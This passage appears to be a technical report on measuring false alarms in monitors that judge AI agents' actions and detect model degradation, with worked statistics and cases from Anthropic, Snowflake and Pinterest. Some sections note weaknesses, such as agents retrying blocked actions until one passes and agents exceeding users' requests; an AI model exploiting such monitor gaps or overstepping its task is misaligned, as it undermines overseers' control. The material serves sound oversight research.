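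If the distributions of acceptable cases in calibration and in use differ by a total variation distance of ε, the conformal bound on the false-positive rate rises from α to at most α + ε. Suppose 2% of an agent's acceptable actions start to involve a tool that was absent from the calibration set. If the monitor flags every use of that tool, a false-positive rate that was limited to 1% could rise to as much as 3%. An operator may notice such a change by watching the traffic, but must recalibrate on new cases to restore the guarantee.

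Filtering can also make the calibration set unrepresentative from the start. If the set contains only cases that an earlier monitor cleared, the threshold will probably be too low for ordinary traffic.

The monitor must stay the same too. Bista and colleagues recommend fixing the complete scoring procedure before calibration and recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) supports recalibrating even after a rewording. They had language models judge agents' trajectories as safe or unsafe under a written policy, then reworded the policy in ways that three people had checked for equivalence. Some rewordings changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts, beyond the changes seen when rerunning the same prompt. For three of the four main judges, the most disruptive edit only moved the exceptions to a separate section at the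 front.

### Variation between repeated runs

A language model's verdict on the same response can change between runs even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judge models ten times on the same material at this setting. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the test. Ayyagari suspects that small rounding differences cause the changes when a server processes requests together, but did not test this.

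The overall rate can remain steady while individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100 between runs, but 21.2% of the outcomes changed. Between the first two runs, the changes nearly cancelled out, with 56 outcomes shifting towards one model and 49 towards the other.

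Most of the variation occurs close to the threshold. In Yorke's test, 43% of tied outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% of the clearest ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev changed its verdict on about 3% of the chemistry answers over five passes, and its average probability for each of those answers was within 0.1 of the threshold.

Running a monitor repeatedly on the same actions gives a more precise false-positive rate, but the gain is much smaller than the number of verdicts suggests. Suppose that out of 10,000 acceptable actions, a monitor always flags 20, flags each of another 40 half of the time, and never flags the rest. Each run produces about 40 false positives, or 0.4%, but two runs share only about 30 of them. Averaging five runs reduces the standard error from 0.063 to 0.056 percentage points. Treating the 50,000 verdicts as independent would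 give 0.028, half the correct figure. Miller therefore recommends averaging the results for each item first and calculating the standard error from those averages.

Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns. They show which flags are unstable, and unstable flags often deserve a second look from a reviewer. An operator could also have the deployed monitor judge each action several times and take the majority verdict. Voting makes individual verdicts steadier, but the monitor then has its own error rates, so the operator has to calibrate it with voting in place.

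Instability matters more when an agent can retry. If the monitor flags an acceptable action half the time, one retry halves the chance that the agent is still blocked. Retries also make a dangerous action more likely to get through. A monitor that catches it 80% of the time on each independent attempt will let it through within three attempts 49% of the time.

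## False alarms in monitors that look for change over time

Some monitors compare a model with an earlier baseline to check whether it has become worse. A false positive from such a monitor is an alarm when the model has not become worse. Engineers run these comparisons after compressing a model, moving it to new hardware or editing its instructions, and some repeat them every week as a precaution.

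### Why an unchanged model's scores vary

A model's answers, like a monitor's verdicts, vary between runs because of random word choice and, even at a temperature of zero, small numerical differences. Computers round as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the serving software and the other requests in the same batch. A tiny difference can change one word, which may then change the rest of the answer. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such harmless differences changed the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%.

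Users also change what they ask. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists changing prompts and user populations among the reasons a deployed system's scores may shift. Suppose a model handles 90% of easy requests well and 60% of hard ones. If hard requests grow from 20% to 30% of the traffic, its overall success rate falls from 84% to 81%, even though the model hasn't changed. Testing with a fixed set of prompts removes this cause of false alarms, but a statistical test still has to allow for the random and numerical variation that remains.

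### Comparing scores prompt by prompt

Kübler and colleagues give the same prompts to the old and the new version, score every answer as right or wrong, and keep only the prompts whose score changed. If the new version is neither better nor worse overall, each of these prompts is as likely to have got worse as better, like the toss of a coin. The exact one-sided McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would produce at least as many "worse" results. If b prompts got worse and c got better, then:

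p = Σ C(b + c, j) / 2^(b + c), for j from b to b + c

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts:

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 450 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 450 |

The model answered 510 prompts correctly before the change and 490 after it. Its score changed on 100 prompts and got worse on 60 of them. If each changed score were equally likely to get better or worse, the probability of 60 or more getting worse would be about 0.03. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever this probability is below 0.05 would raise one here.

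A test that ignores the pairing treats the two results as separate samples of 1,000 prompts. It puts the standard error of the difference at 2.2 percentage points instead of the correct 1.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.19, so it would raise no alarm. Much of the variation in each score comes from the choice of prompts, which affects both versions alike and cancels out when the evaluator compares them prompt by prompt.

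The number of prompts needed depends on how many scores change as well as on the size of the drop. To detect a drop of δ with 80% probability, testing at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about this many prompts:

N = 6.2 × (share of prompts whose score changes) / δ²

If 4% of scores change between versions, detecting a drop of 0.3 percentage points takes about 27,000 prompts. Prompts that both versions always get right, or always get wrong, use compute without helping to detect a change. Kübler and colleagues ran one model, with some randomness in its output, ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. A later test of a compressed model would still have caught 89% of the changed scores without those questions. The risk of dropping them is that a new kind of fault could affect those same questions.

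### Systems known to be unchanged

To measure how often a monitor of this kind raises false alarms, an evaluator needs comparisons in which they know that nothing got worse. These serve the same purpose as acceptable responses do in testing a monitor that judges single responses. The simplest way to get such a comparison is to run the same system twice.

Kübler and colleagues made four such comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a suite of 25,282 questions. They repeated the identical command, switched to other serving software, used one graphics processor instead of eight, and moved to an older type of processor. In theory none of this affects the answers. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores changed anyway, but about as many improved as worsened, and the test raised no alarm. They then tested compressed versions, which store or process numbers less precisely to save memory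 and time. These are some of the results, with p calculated over all questions together:

| Model and change | Scores that changed | Drop in accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command again | 1.3% | none | 0.63 |
| 8B, older processor | 2.7% | none | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit version | 8.7% | none | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 points | below 0.00001 |
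| 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 4.2% | 0.29 points | 0.025 |

The third and fourth rows differ little in how many scores changed, but only the fourth shows a real decline. A rule that raises an alarm when more than 5% of scores change, which Kübler and colleagues took from earlier work, would have flagged both. The test also caught an unplanned fault. A 4-bit version of the 70B model lost 39 points, apparently because of a bug in the serving software, since it lost much less when the team ran it with other software.

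The paper's claim that the method can detect a drop of 0.3% is based on the last row, and that result is close to the limit of what the test can do. Kübler and colleagues combine the benchmarks in three ways and raise an alarm if any of the three p-values is below 5%. This guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% would require a threshold of 1.7%, and none of the three p-values for this model was that low. A pooled test of this size would detect a true drop of 0.3 points about two times in three.

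Four comparisons without an alarm are also weak evidence about the false-positive rate. Even if they were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 53%, and they are not independent because they share one baseline run. The case for the test therefore rests on its mathematics, which assumes that the prompts are independent. Confirming a rate below 5% by experiment would again take 59 independent cases without a false alarm.

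### The cost of looking every week

A false-positive rate of 5% per comparison sounds modest, but a team that tests every week makes 52 comparisons a year. If the system never changes and the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

The team should expect two or three false alarms a year. If it compares each week's results with the same baseline run, the comparisons aren't independent. A baseline that scored unusually well by chance makes every later week look worse, so false alarms come in clusters, with none in some years and many in others.

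Lowering the limit for p from 5% to about 0.1% brings the yearly probability of a false alarm back to 5%, but makes the monitor less sensitive. With 100 changed scores, the number that must get worse to trigger an alarm rises from 59 to 66. The drop in the worked example, with 60 worse and 40 better, would no longer trigger an alarm.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined what it describes as common industry practice, which is to rerun a test at the 5% level on a moving window each time a new observation arrives. This procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

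Some statistical tests stay valid however often someone checks the results. They work like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model has got worse. The gambler's money grows by 20% each time the model does worse on a prompt than it did before, and shrinks by 20% each time it does better. If the model hasn't changed, these bets are fair, and the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The monitor can therefore check after every prompt and raise an alarm if the money reaches $20.

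After 60 worse and 40 better results, the gambler has about 7.5 units, which is below the 20 needed for an alarm. At the same ratio, the gambler would reach 20 units after about 150 changed scores. A single McNemar test on the first 100 changed scores would already have raised an alarm, but its 5% limit on the false-alarm rate holds only if the evaluator fixed the number of prompts in advance and tested once.

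### Change-point detection

If a model works well for a year and then gets worse, a gambler who has been betting all year that a decline had already begun will have lost nearly everything and will need a long run of wins to recover. Change-point methods are designed for declines that start at an unknown time.

The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which this week's score lies below the baseline. The monitor keeps a running sum:

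S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, such as 4. In ordinary weeks, subtracting 0.5 pulls the sum back towards zero. The sum can't go below zero, so a good year can't hide a later decline. Suppose the scores in six successive weeks are 1.2, 0.3, 1.5, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6 standard deviations below the baseline. None of these would fail a weekly test at the 5% level, which requires a drop of 1.64 standard deviations. The sum after each week is 0.7, 0.5, 1.5, 2.1, 3.0 and 4.1, so the monitor raises an alarm in the sixth week.

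A monitor that runs indefinitely will raise a false alarm eventually, so the usual measure is how long that takes on average if nothing changes. Statisticians call this the average run length to a false alarm. They weigh it against the detection delay, the average time between a real change and the alarm. For weekly scores that vary independently and follow a normal distribution, three rules compare as follows:

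| Rule | Average weeks to a false alarm | Average weeks to detect a drop of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly test at 5% | 20 | 4 |
| Weekly test at 0.3% | 340 | 25 |
| CUSUM with threshold 4 | 340 | 8 |

CUSUM takes longer than the 5% test to detect the drop, but it raises false alarms far less often. It detects the drop three times as fast as a weekly test with the same average time to a false alarm.

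A monitor that averages 340 weeks (about six and a half years) before a false alarm still has about a 14% chance of raising one within the first year. A company that runs a hundred such monitors, one for each combination of model, language and task, should expect a false alarm every three or four weeks.

The betting method can also be adapted to detect late changes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a new gambler with 1 unit of money joins at every step, so that one always starts betting close to the change. The monitor raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined money reaches a threshold. If the bets are fair, a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations before a false alarm.

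The guarantee on false alarms requires the average behaviour of the unchanged system, which in practice can only be estimated from examples. Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds in the limit of many examples, and in their experiments as few as 30 were enough. Their method also lets the monitor revise what it looks for as data arrive, which usually invalidates such guarantees. Adaptive monitors found changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm rate on three sets of real text and image data, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes.

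The theory assumes that observations are independent and that their distribution stays the same until the system changes. Real traffic often violates both assumptions, because users return with related requests and behave differently at weekends. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that its monitor may raise more false alarms in the long run if the data stream is unsteady before any decline begins.

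### Detectors that failed on healthy runs

As with other monitors, the threshold must be tested on runs that weren't used to set it. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) monitored a small model during further training by tracking five statistics of its internal activity for both rises and falls. Wang trained three healthy copies that differed only in their random starting conditions, set the thresholds on two and tested the monitor on the third, then repeated this so that each copy served once as the test.

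The monitor raised a false alarm on the healthy test copy all three times, after 60, 460 and 450 training steps. It also detected every deliberately damaged copy within 60 steps. The thresholds were far outside the variation within any one healthy run, but the healthy runs differed from one another by even more. Two runs are too few to estimate how much a third may differ. In a simulation with 12 unrelated signals, thresholds that produced no alarms on two calibration series produced at least one alarm on 98.5% of new healthy series.

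Wang got better results from a much simpler monitor, which measured how well the model predicted a fixed set of held-out text. It raised no false alarms on the healthy copies, and in eight of the nine tests it detected the damage at least as early as the internal statistics did.

Keeping a task equally difficult doesn't ensure that performance stays constant, which can make it hard to find healthy runs for calibration. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) had models keep track of budgets, stocks and similar records over conversations of 100 turns. Some conversations kept the questions equally difficult throughout and were supposed to serve as the unchanged cases for calibration. But the models lost track of the records even there, and accuracy over all conversations fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Because the supposedly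 unchanged cases contained a real decline, no threshold kept the false-alarm rate on them below 5% for most versions of the accuracy monitor.

Şenol then replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the records, which prevented the collapse, and made the questions harder partway through some conversations. A detector that tracked the coherence of the model's reasoning signalled a change in 11 of 18 changed conversations for one model and 16 of 18 for another. It also signalled a change in 6 of 12 unchanged conversations for the first model and 3 of 12 for the second, which are false-positive rates of 50% and 25%.

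One conversation contains too little evidence for a reliable verdict. For a model that is 80% accurate, Şenol calculates that a single test on 20 turns can reliably detect only a drop of 24 percentage points or more. If the monitor tests again at each of 67 turns and keeps the same overall false-alarm rate, the drop must be at least 38 points. Pooling 18 conversations reduces this to 9 points. But pooling leaves fewer unchanged cases on which to test for false alarms. When conversations were pooled in groups of six, each model had only two unchanged groups. Even if neither set off an alarm, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 78%.

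Calibrating a detector to limit false alarms can also make it miss most real changes. After Li adjusted another standard change-point method to meet its false-alarm limit, the method detected a real change in only 8% of cases.

### Different or worse

Many change detectors test only whether a model's outputs have changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial model services hourly for more than four months, using the probabilities they assigned to single words, and found 37 suspected changes. Providers rarely announce such changes, so there was no reference for counting false alarms, and the method can't show whether any of the changes did harm. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines a false positive as wrongly detecting a change. An alarm about a harmless update is correct under that definition, but it is a false positive for an operator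 who wants to know whether quality has fallen.

The size of a difference is a poor guide to harm. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models deviated from a trusted original. The deviation had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Services whose answers occasionally deviated greatly did worse on longer command-line tasks, but seven services are too few to establish a pattern.

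Some signals move the wrong way when a model gets worse. When Wang trained a model repeatedly on the same eight examples, its error on other text rose by 75% relative to a healthy copy. A statistic that engineers usually expect to fall in a damaged model also rose, so a monitor that checks only for falls would have ranked this copy as the healthiest. In Şenol's conversations, repeated answers became more alike while accuracy collapsed, which can happen when a model loses track of a budget and keeps giving similar wrong answers.

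An evaluator can avoid alarms about harmless differences by scoring quality, but someone has to define quality. Suppose an update makes a model answer in bullet points instead of paragraphs, with the same content. A language model compares 1,000 pairs of old and new answers, rates 900 pairs as equally good, and prefers the paragraphs in 80 of the other 100. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about one in a billion. The judge clearly prefers the paragraphs, but the new answers may serve readers just as well. The test limits false alarms about a fall in the score, but if the scoring rule penalises something harmless, more data makes a false alarm more likely. The choices about contested responses and the labelling errors described earlier therefore affect these monitors too.

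An update can also improve a model on some tasks and harm it on others. One of Wang's training runs improved the model's predictions on mathematics problems but made them worse on general instructions. Whether an alarm about such an update is false depends on which of the two the operator wanted to protect.

Scores can fall overnight when the provider of the judging model releases a new version, even if the product stays the same. Li guards against this with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people labelled before monitoring began. The current judge keeps rescoring these answers. Since the answers and the human labels never change, a growing gap between the judge's scores and the labels means that the judge has changed. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs with a real change of judge version and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter scoring prompt.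 When the alarms for the product and the anchor set go off close together, Li's rule always attributes them to the judge, so a product that declines at the same time as the judge changes may go unnoticed at first.

Human labels can also show whether a shift in live traffic does harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from a language model. In a question-answering test, the monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout. The extra certainty delayed detection, and with one of the labelling models the alarm came on average about 300 steps after the questions had become harder.

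### Two declines that routine evaluation missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. These faults were accidental, unlike those that evaluators inject in tests. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the software that selects each word discard the most likely word.

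Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Averages would have shown little, partly because the routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. If the wrong servers lowered the success rate on those requests by 20 percentage points, the average would have dropped by 0.16 points. Detecting that drop would have taken about 120,000 prompts if 5% of scores changed between runs. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of requests. With the same 20-point loss, the average would have dropped by 3.2 points, which could be detected with a few hundred prompts, but only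 if they went through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). Again there were three causes, all of them in the products built around the model:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed this on April 7.
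- On March 26, an update introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.
- On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to write more briefly, which harmed coding. It removed the instruction on April 20.

Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. The interface that other companies use to access the models was unaffected, so a monitor that tested only that interface would have correctly raised no alarm. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug that deleted reasoning harder to reproduce inside the company.

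Anthropic had tested the instruction to write briefly for several weeks and seen no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, it ran a broader set, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. A team that runs many evaluations will see some drops by chance, and Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or how large they were. But the drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation.

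An alarm about the lower reasoning effort is harder to classify. Anthropic knew from its own tests that answers would be slightly worse but much faster, and considered the tradeoff worthwhile. Many users disagreed, and Anthropic later called it the wrong tradeoff. An alarm on March 5 would have reflected a real drop in quality that the company had chosen to accept, so it would have been a false positive by the company's standard at the time but correct by the standard it adopted in April.

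## Measuring false positives after deployment

Once a monitor is deployed, people usually review only the responses it flags. They can calculate the monitor's precision from these reviews, but to calculate its false-positive rate they would also need to know how many acceptable responses it let pass, and to calculate its detection rate they would need to know how many degraded responses it missed.

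Reporting rules can blur the difference between the false-positive rate and other measures of error. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that moderate content automatically to publish a "possible rate of error". The official template includes "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", but not the false-positive rate. A platform can calculate precision from the content it removed, but to calculate recall (the detection rate), it also has to search the content it left up.

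### Snowflake's review of 610 flags

Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, has built a monitor that reads whole sessions of AI agents and looks for dangerous activity. It tested the monitor on stored internal data and published a review of 610 flagged sessions:

| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
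| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

The precision is 3.4%, or at most 8% if all 28 open cases turn out to be correct flags. Most false flags were for legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks.

The false-positive rate can't be calculated from this table because Snowflake doesn't say how many sessions the monitor judged. The 561 false flags would mean a rate of about 5.6% if it judged 10,000 sessions, but about 0.06% if it judged 1,000,000.

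These figures come from Snowflake, which says they don't represent accuracy in production because the monitor selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The monitor is meant to catch users who misuse agents, but the confirmed cases also include agents that went beyond what the user had asked. Counting only misuse by users would make the precision even lower.

In a separate account of the system, Snowflake reports that it checks about 18,000 agent trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them. A useful monitor's false-positive rate can't exceed its flag rate, so the false-positive rate per trajectory must be below 0.2%. This limit can't be applied to the 610 sessions, which may come from another version of the monitor and are counted in different units.

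When degraded responses are rare, the operator can simply divide the false flags by all traffic:

false-positive rate ≈ share of traffic flagged × (1 − precision)

If a monitor flags 0.2% of traffic and 10% of its flags are correct, its false-positive rate is about 0.18%. To estimate this rate, the operator only needs to count how many items the monitor judged and how many it flagged, then check a random sample of the flags.

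The number of false positives and the number it is divided by must use the same unit. In one of Snowflake's trials, the monitor read about 12,000 trajectories from engineers and flagged three people. One case was real, because an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing ordinary development work that looked like network mapping. Dividing 2 by 12,000 would not give a false-positive rate, because the 2 counts people and the 12,000 counts trajectories. A rate per person requires the number of engineers, which Snowflake doesn't report.

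### Verification bias

An operator may also have verdicts on a few unflagged responses, perhaps because users complained about them. Calculating both error rates from all the verdicts on file can give badly wrong results. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which doctors screen 500 patients with a scan and confirm the disease by biopsy:

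| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found the disease | 50 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan's false-positive rate is 25/60, or 42%, and its detection rate is 50/55, or 91%. Both figures are much too high because three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with normal scans did. The calculation therefore omits most of the healthy patients whom the scan cleared and most of the patients whose disease it missed.

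Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that applies the biopsy results to everyone with the same scan result. Two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found the disease, so about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans should have it. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found it, so about 50 of the 400 patients with normal scans should have it too. The corrected false-positive rate is 33/383, or 9%, and the corrected detection rate is 67/117, or 57%.

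The correction assumes that the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed a trial that gave 403 men three screening tests for prostate cancer. Only one of the 221 men who tested negative on all three had a biopsy, and he was not typical of the group because he had it after software found a lesion on his scan. Day and colleagues repeat the usual recommendation to examine a random share of the people who test negative. The equivalent for a monitor is to examine a random sample of unflagged responses, not just those that users complained about.

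Even with a random sample, the detection rate can depend on very few cases. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found the disease in two patients instead of five, the corrected detection rate would be 77%. It would be 87% with one patient and 100% with none. The false-positive rate would change far less, from 8.7% with five patients to 7.7% with none. In simulations by Cronin and Vickers, a screening study of 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom had the definitive examination, measured the AUROC about as precisely as a study of 100 patients who all had the examination.

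Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called "selective labels", as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains.

### Auditing a sample of all traffic

An audit avoids verification bias by choosing responses at random, with known probabilities, from everything the monitor judged. A simple random sample would contain few flagged responses and even fewer degraded ones, so the evaluator divides the responses into bands by monitor score and samples the high bands more heavily.

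Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 actions in a week and flags those that get 8 or more out of 10. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Score | Actions | Audited | Weight | Found acceptable | Found degraded | Estimated acceptable | Estimated degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 (flagged) | 1,000 | 250 | 4 | 200 | 50 | 800 | 200 |
| 5–7 | 4,000 | 400 | 10 | 388 | 12 | 3,880 | 120 |
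| 0–4 | 95,000 | 950 | 100 | 949 | 1 | 94,900 | 100 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,600 | | 1,537 | 63 | 99,580 | 420 |

Each audited action's weight is one divided by its probability of being sampled. One in four flagged actions entered the audit, so each of those counts as four. The estimated false-positive rate is 800/99,580, or 0.80%, and the estimated detection rate is 200/420, or 48%. Without the weights, the same labels would give a false-positive rate of 13% and a detection rate of 79%.

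In general, if πᵢ is the probability that action i enters the audit:

false-positive rate = Σ 1/πᵢ over flagged acceptable actions / Σ 1/πᵢ over all acceptable actions

Both sums include only audited actions. Every action must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that the audit never samples.

The estimate is valid even if the monitor's scores are inaccurate, because the evaluator samples at random within each score band and knows how large each band is. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about a similar audit that sorts a model's answers by the model's stated confidence.

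*Don't Match the Noise* (2026) points out that small sampling probabilities have the drawback of producing large weights. In the invented example, the single degraded action found in the lowest band counts as 100. The 95% interval for that band runs from about 3 to about 560 degraded actions, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 23% to 62%, even if the other bands were known exactly. The false-positive rate is much more certain, at 0.76% to 0.85% for that week's traffic, because it depends mainly on the 250 audited flags.

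To hide the scores and the monitor's verdicts from reviewers, the evaluator has to cut a live log off at the action, because the denial and the agent's reaction appear right after a blocked action. The example leaves out contested actions for simplicity.

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, used this kind of weighting with only 180 labels. The study asked how many of the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language could instead be enforced by one of its built-in controls. A language model sorted 4,661 passages into three groups, and two security practitioners independently labelled 60 passages from each group without seeing the model's answers:

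| Model's verdict | Passages | Labelled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a security rule | 3,791 | 60 | 63.18 |
| Security rule, no matching control | 726 | 60 | 12.10 |
| Security rule with a matching control | 144 | 60 | 2.40 |

According to the model, 16.6% of the security rules had a matching control. The weighted estimate from the practitioners' final labels was 4.4%, with a 95% interval from 2.6% to 6.7%. Yan attributes most of the difference to how strictly a control had to match, since one practitioner's looser reading gave 14.3%. The audit also showed that the model had overlooked about a third of the security rules. An audit limited to passages the model had identified as rules would have missed this.

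Leaving out the weights can change an error estimate even when the sample looks balanced. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) audited generated code and drew 15% of its sample from the weakest tier of models, which had produced only 2% of the accepted code in the population. Weighting lowered the two main error estimates by about four percentage points each.

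Pinterest runs an audit of this kind every day, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The audit estimates what share of the content users view breaks a given policy. An item's chance of selection depends on how often people saw it and on a risk score from the models that enforce the policies. A small constant added to the score keeps low-scoring items in the draw. The risk score is never used as a label, and the weights remove its influence on the average result.

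This sampling increased the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, using the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then had enormous weights. Pinterest measures how common violations are, but an operator who also recorded whether the monitor flagged each sampled item could calculate a false-positive rate from the same labels.

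### Appeals, overrides and approvals as labels

Users provide many verdicts for free when they appeal against a flag, override a block or approve an action. These verdicts help find individual mistakes, but they make poor reference labels.

Appeals come only from people who were flagged and thought it worth complaining. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 flags are false, and that users appeal against 20% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones. Reviewers decide all 95 appeals correctly and uphold 60. An operator who divides the upheld appeals by the total number of flags would conclude that 6% of flags are false, while one who divides them by the number of appeals would conclude that 63% are. The true figure is 30%. The number of upheld appeals is a lower limit on the number of false flags, provided that reviewers uphold only justified appeals, but the share of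 appeals upheld can be above or below the true rate.

Many users never learn that there was a denial to appeal, because auto mode sends it to the agent. User reports of missed violations are no more reliable. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the measured share of violating content and confirmed user reports.

An override shows that the user wanted the action, but the operator's standard may still forbid it. Overrides can also go unrecorded. Auto mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. According to Anthropic, a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. If they run it by hand, the monitor's log may show the block but not the override.

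Approvals have the opposite problem, because people give them too freely. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A rejected plan may only need changes, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that approval depends as much on the kind of prompt as on the action.

Another automated system's flags can also determine which cases get graded. The sessions that Anthropic graded for harm in May and June 2026 were all flagged by its safety pipeline and came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary use. The comparison could also mislead if the pipeline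 flags the two kinds of session for different reasons. For instance, if blocked attempts make the pipeline more likely to flag a session, the auto mode group would contain more sessions in which no harm occurred.

### How blocking changes later data

A monitor that blocks actions changes the traffic on which an operator later measures it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies two effects that occur together. First, a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A judge, for example, learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only after granting bail. Second, a deployed model changes how people behave.

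When a monitor blocks an agent's command, nobody sees what the command would have done, so reviewers have to judge it without its result. The agent's retries after a block can also add false positives, as in the test by Ji and colleagues. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 acceptable actions and the monitor wrongly blocks 4 of them. If the agent tries each of the 4 twice more in a slightly different form, and the monitor blocks those attempts too, the log will contain 12 false positives in 1,008 actions. The measured rate is then 1.2%, whereas a test on recorded actions, where nothing is retried, would have given 0.4%. Reporting first attempts separately from retries makes the two figures comparable.

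Blocking can also make the rate look too low. Because auto mode stops the agent after repeated denials, the sessions with the most false positives may end before more can occur. Users who find a monitor too disruptive may stop using it, which removes the work it handles worst from the log. Claude Code users already do this with permission prompts, starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that bypasses them.

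Precision can fall because the monitor is working: if agents learn from denials to attempt fewer unauthorised actions, the base rate drops.

An operator can see what the traffic would look like without blocking by having the monitor record its verdicts but not enforce them in a small, random share of sessions. This is reasonable only where mistakes are easy to undo, such as in a sandbox, so the result won't cover the irreversible actions that matter most.

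### When a measured rate expires

A false-positive rate applies to the monitor, kind of traffic and standard used to measure it. It can become outdated when any of these changes, as happened when coding agents began to trigger an old Sophos rule.

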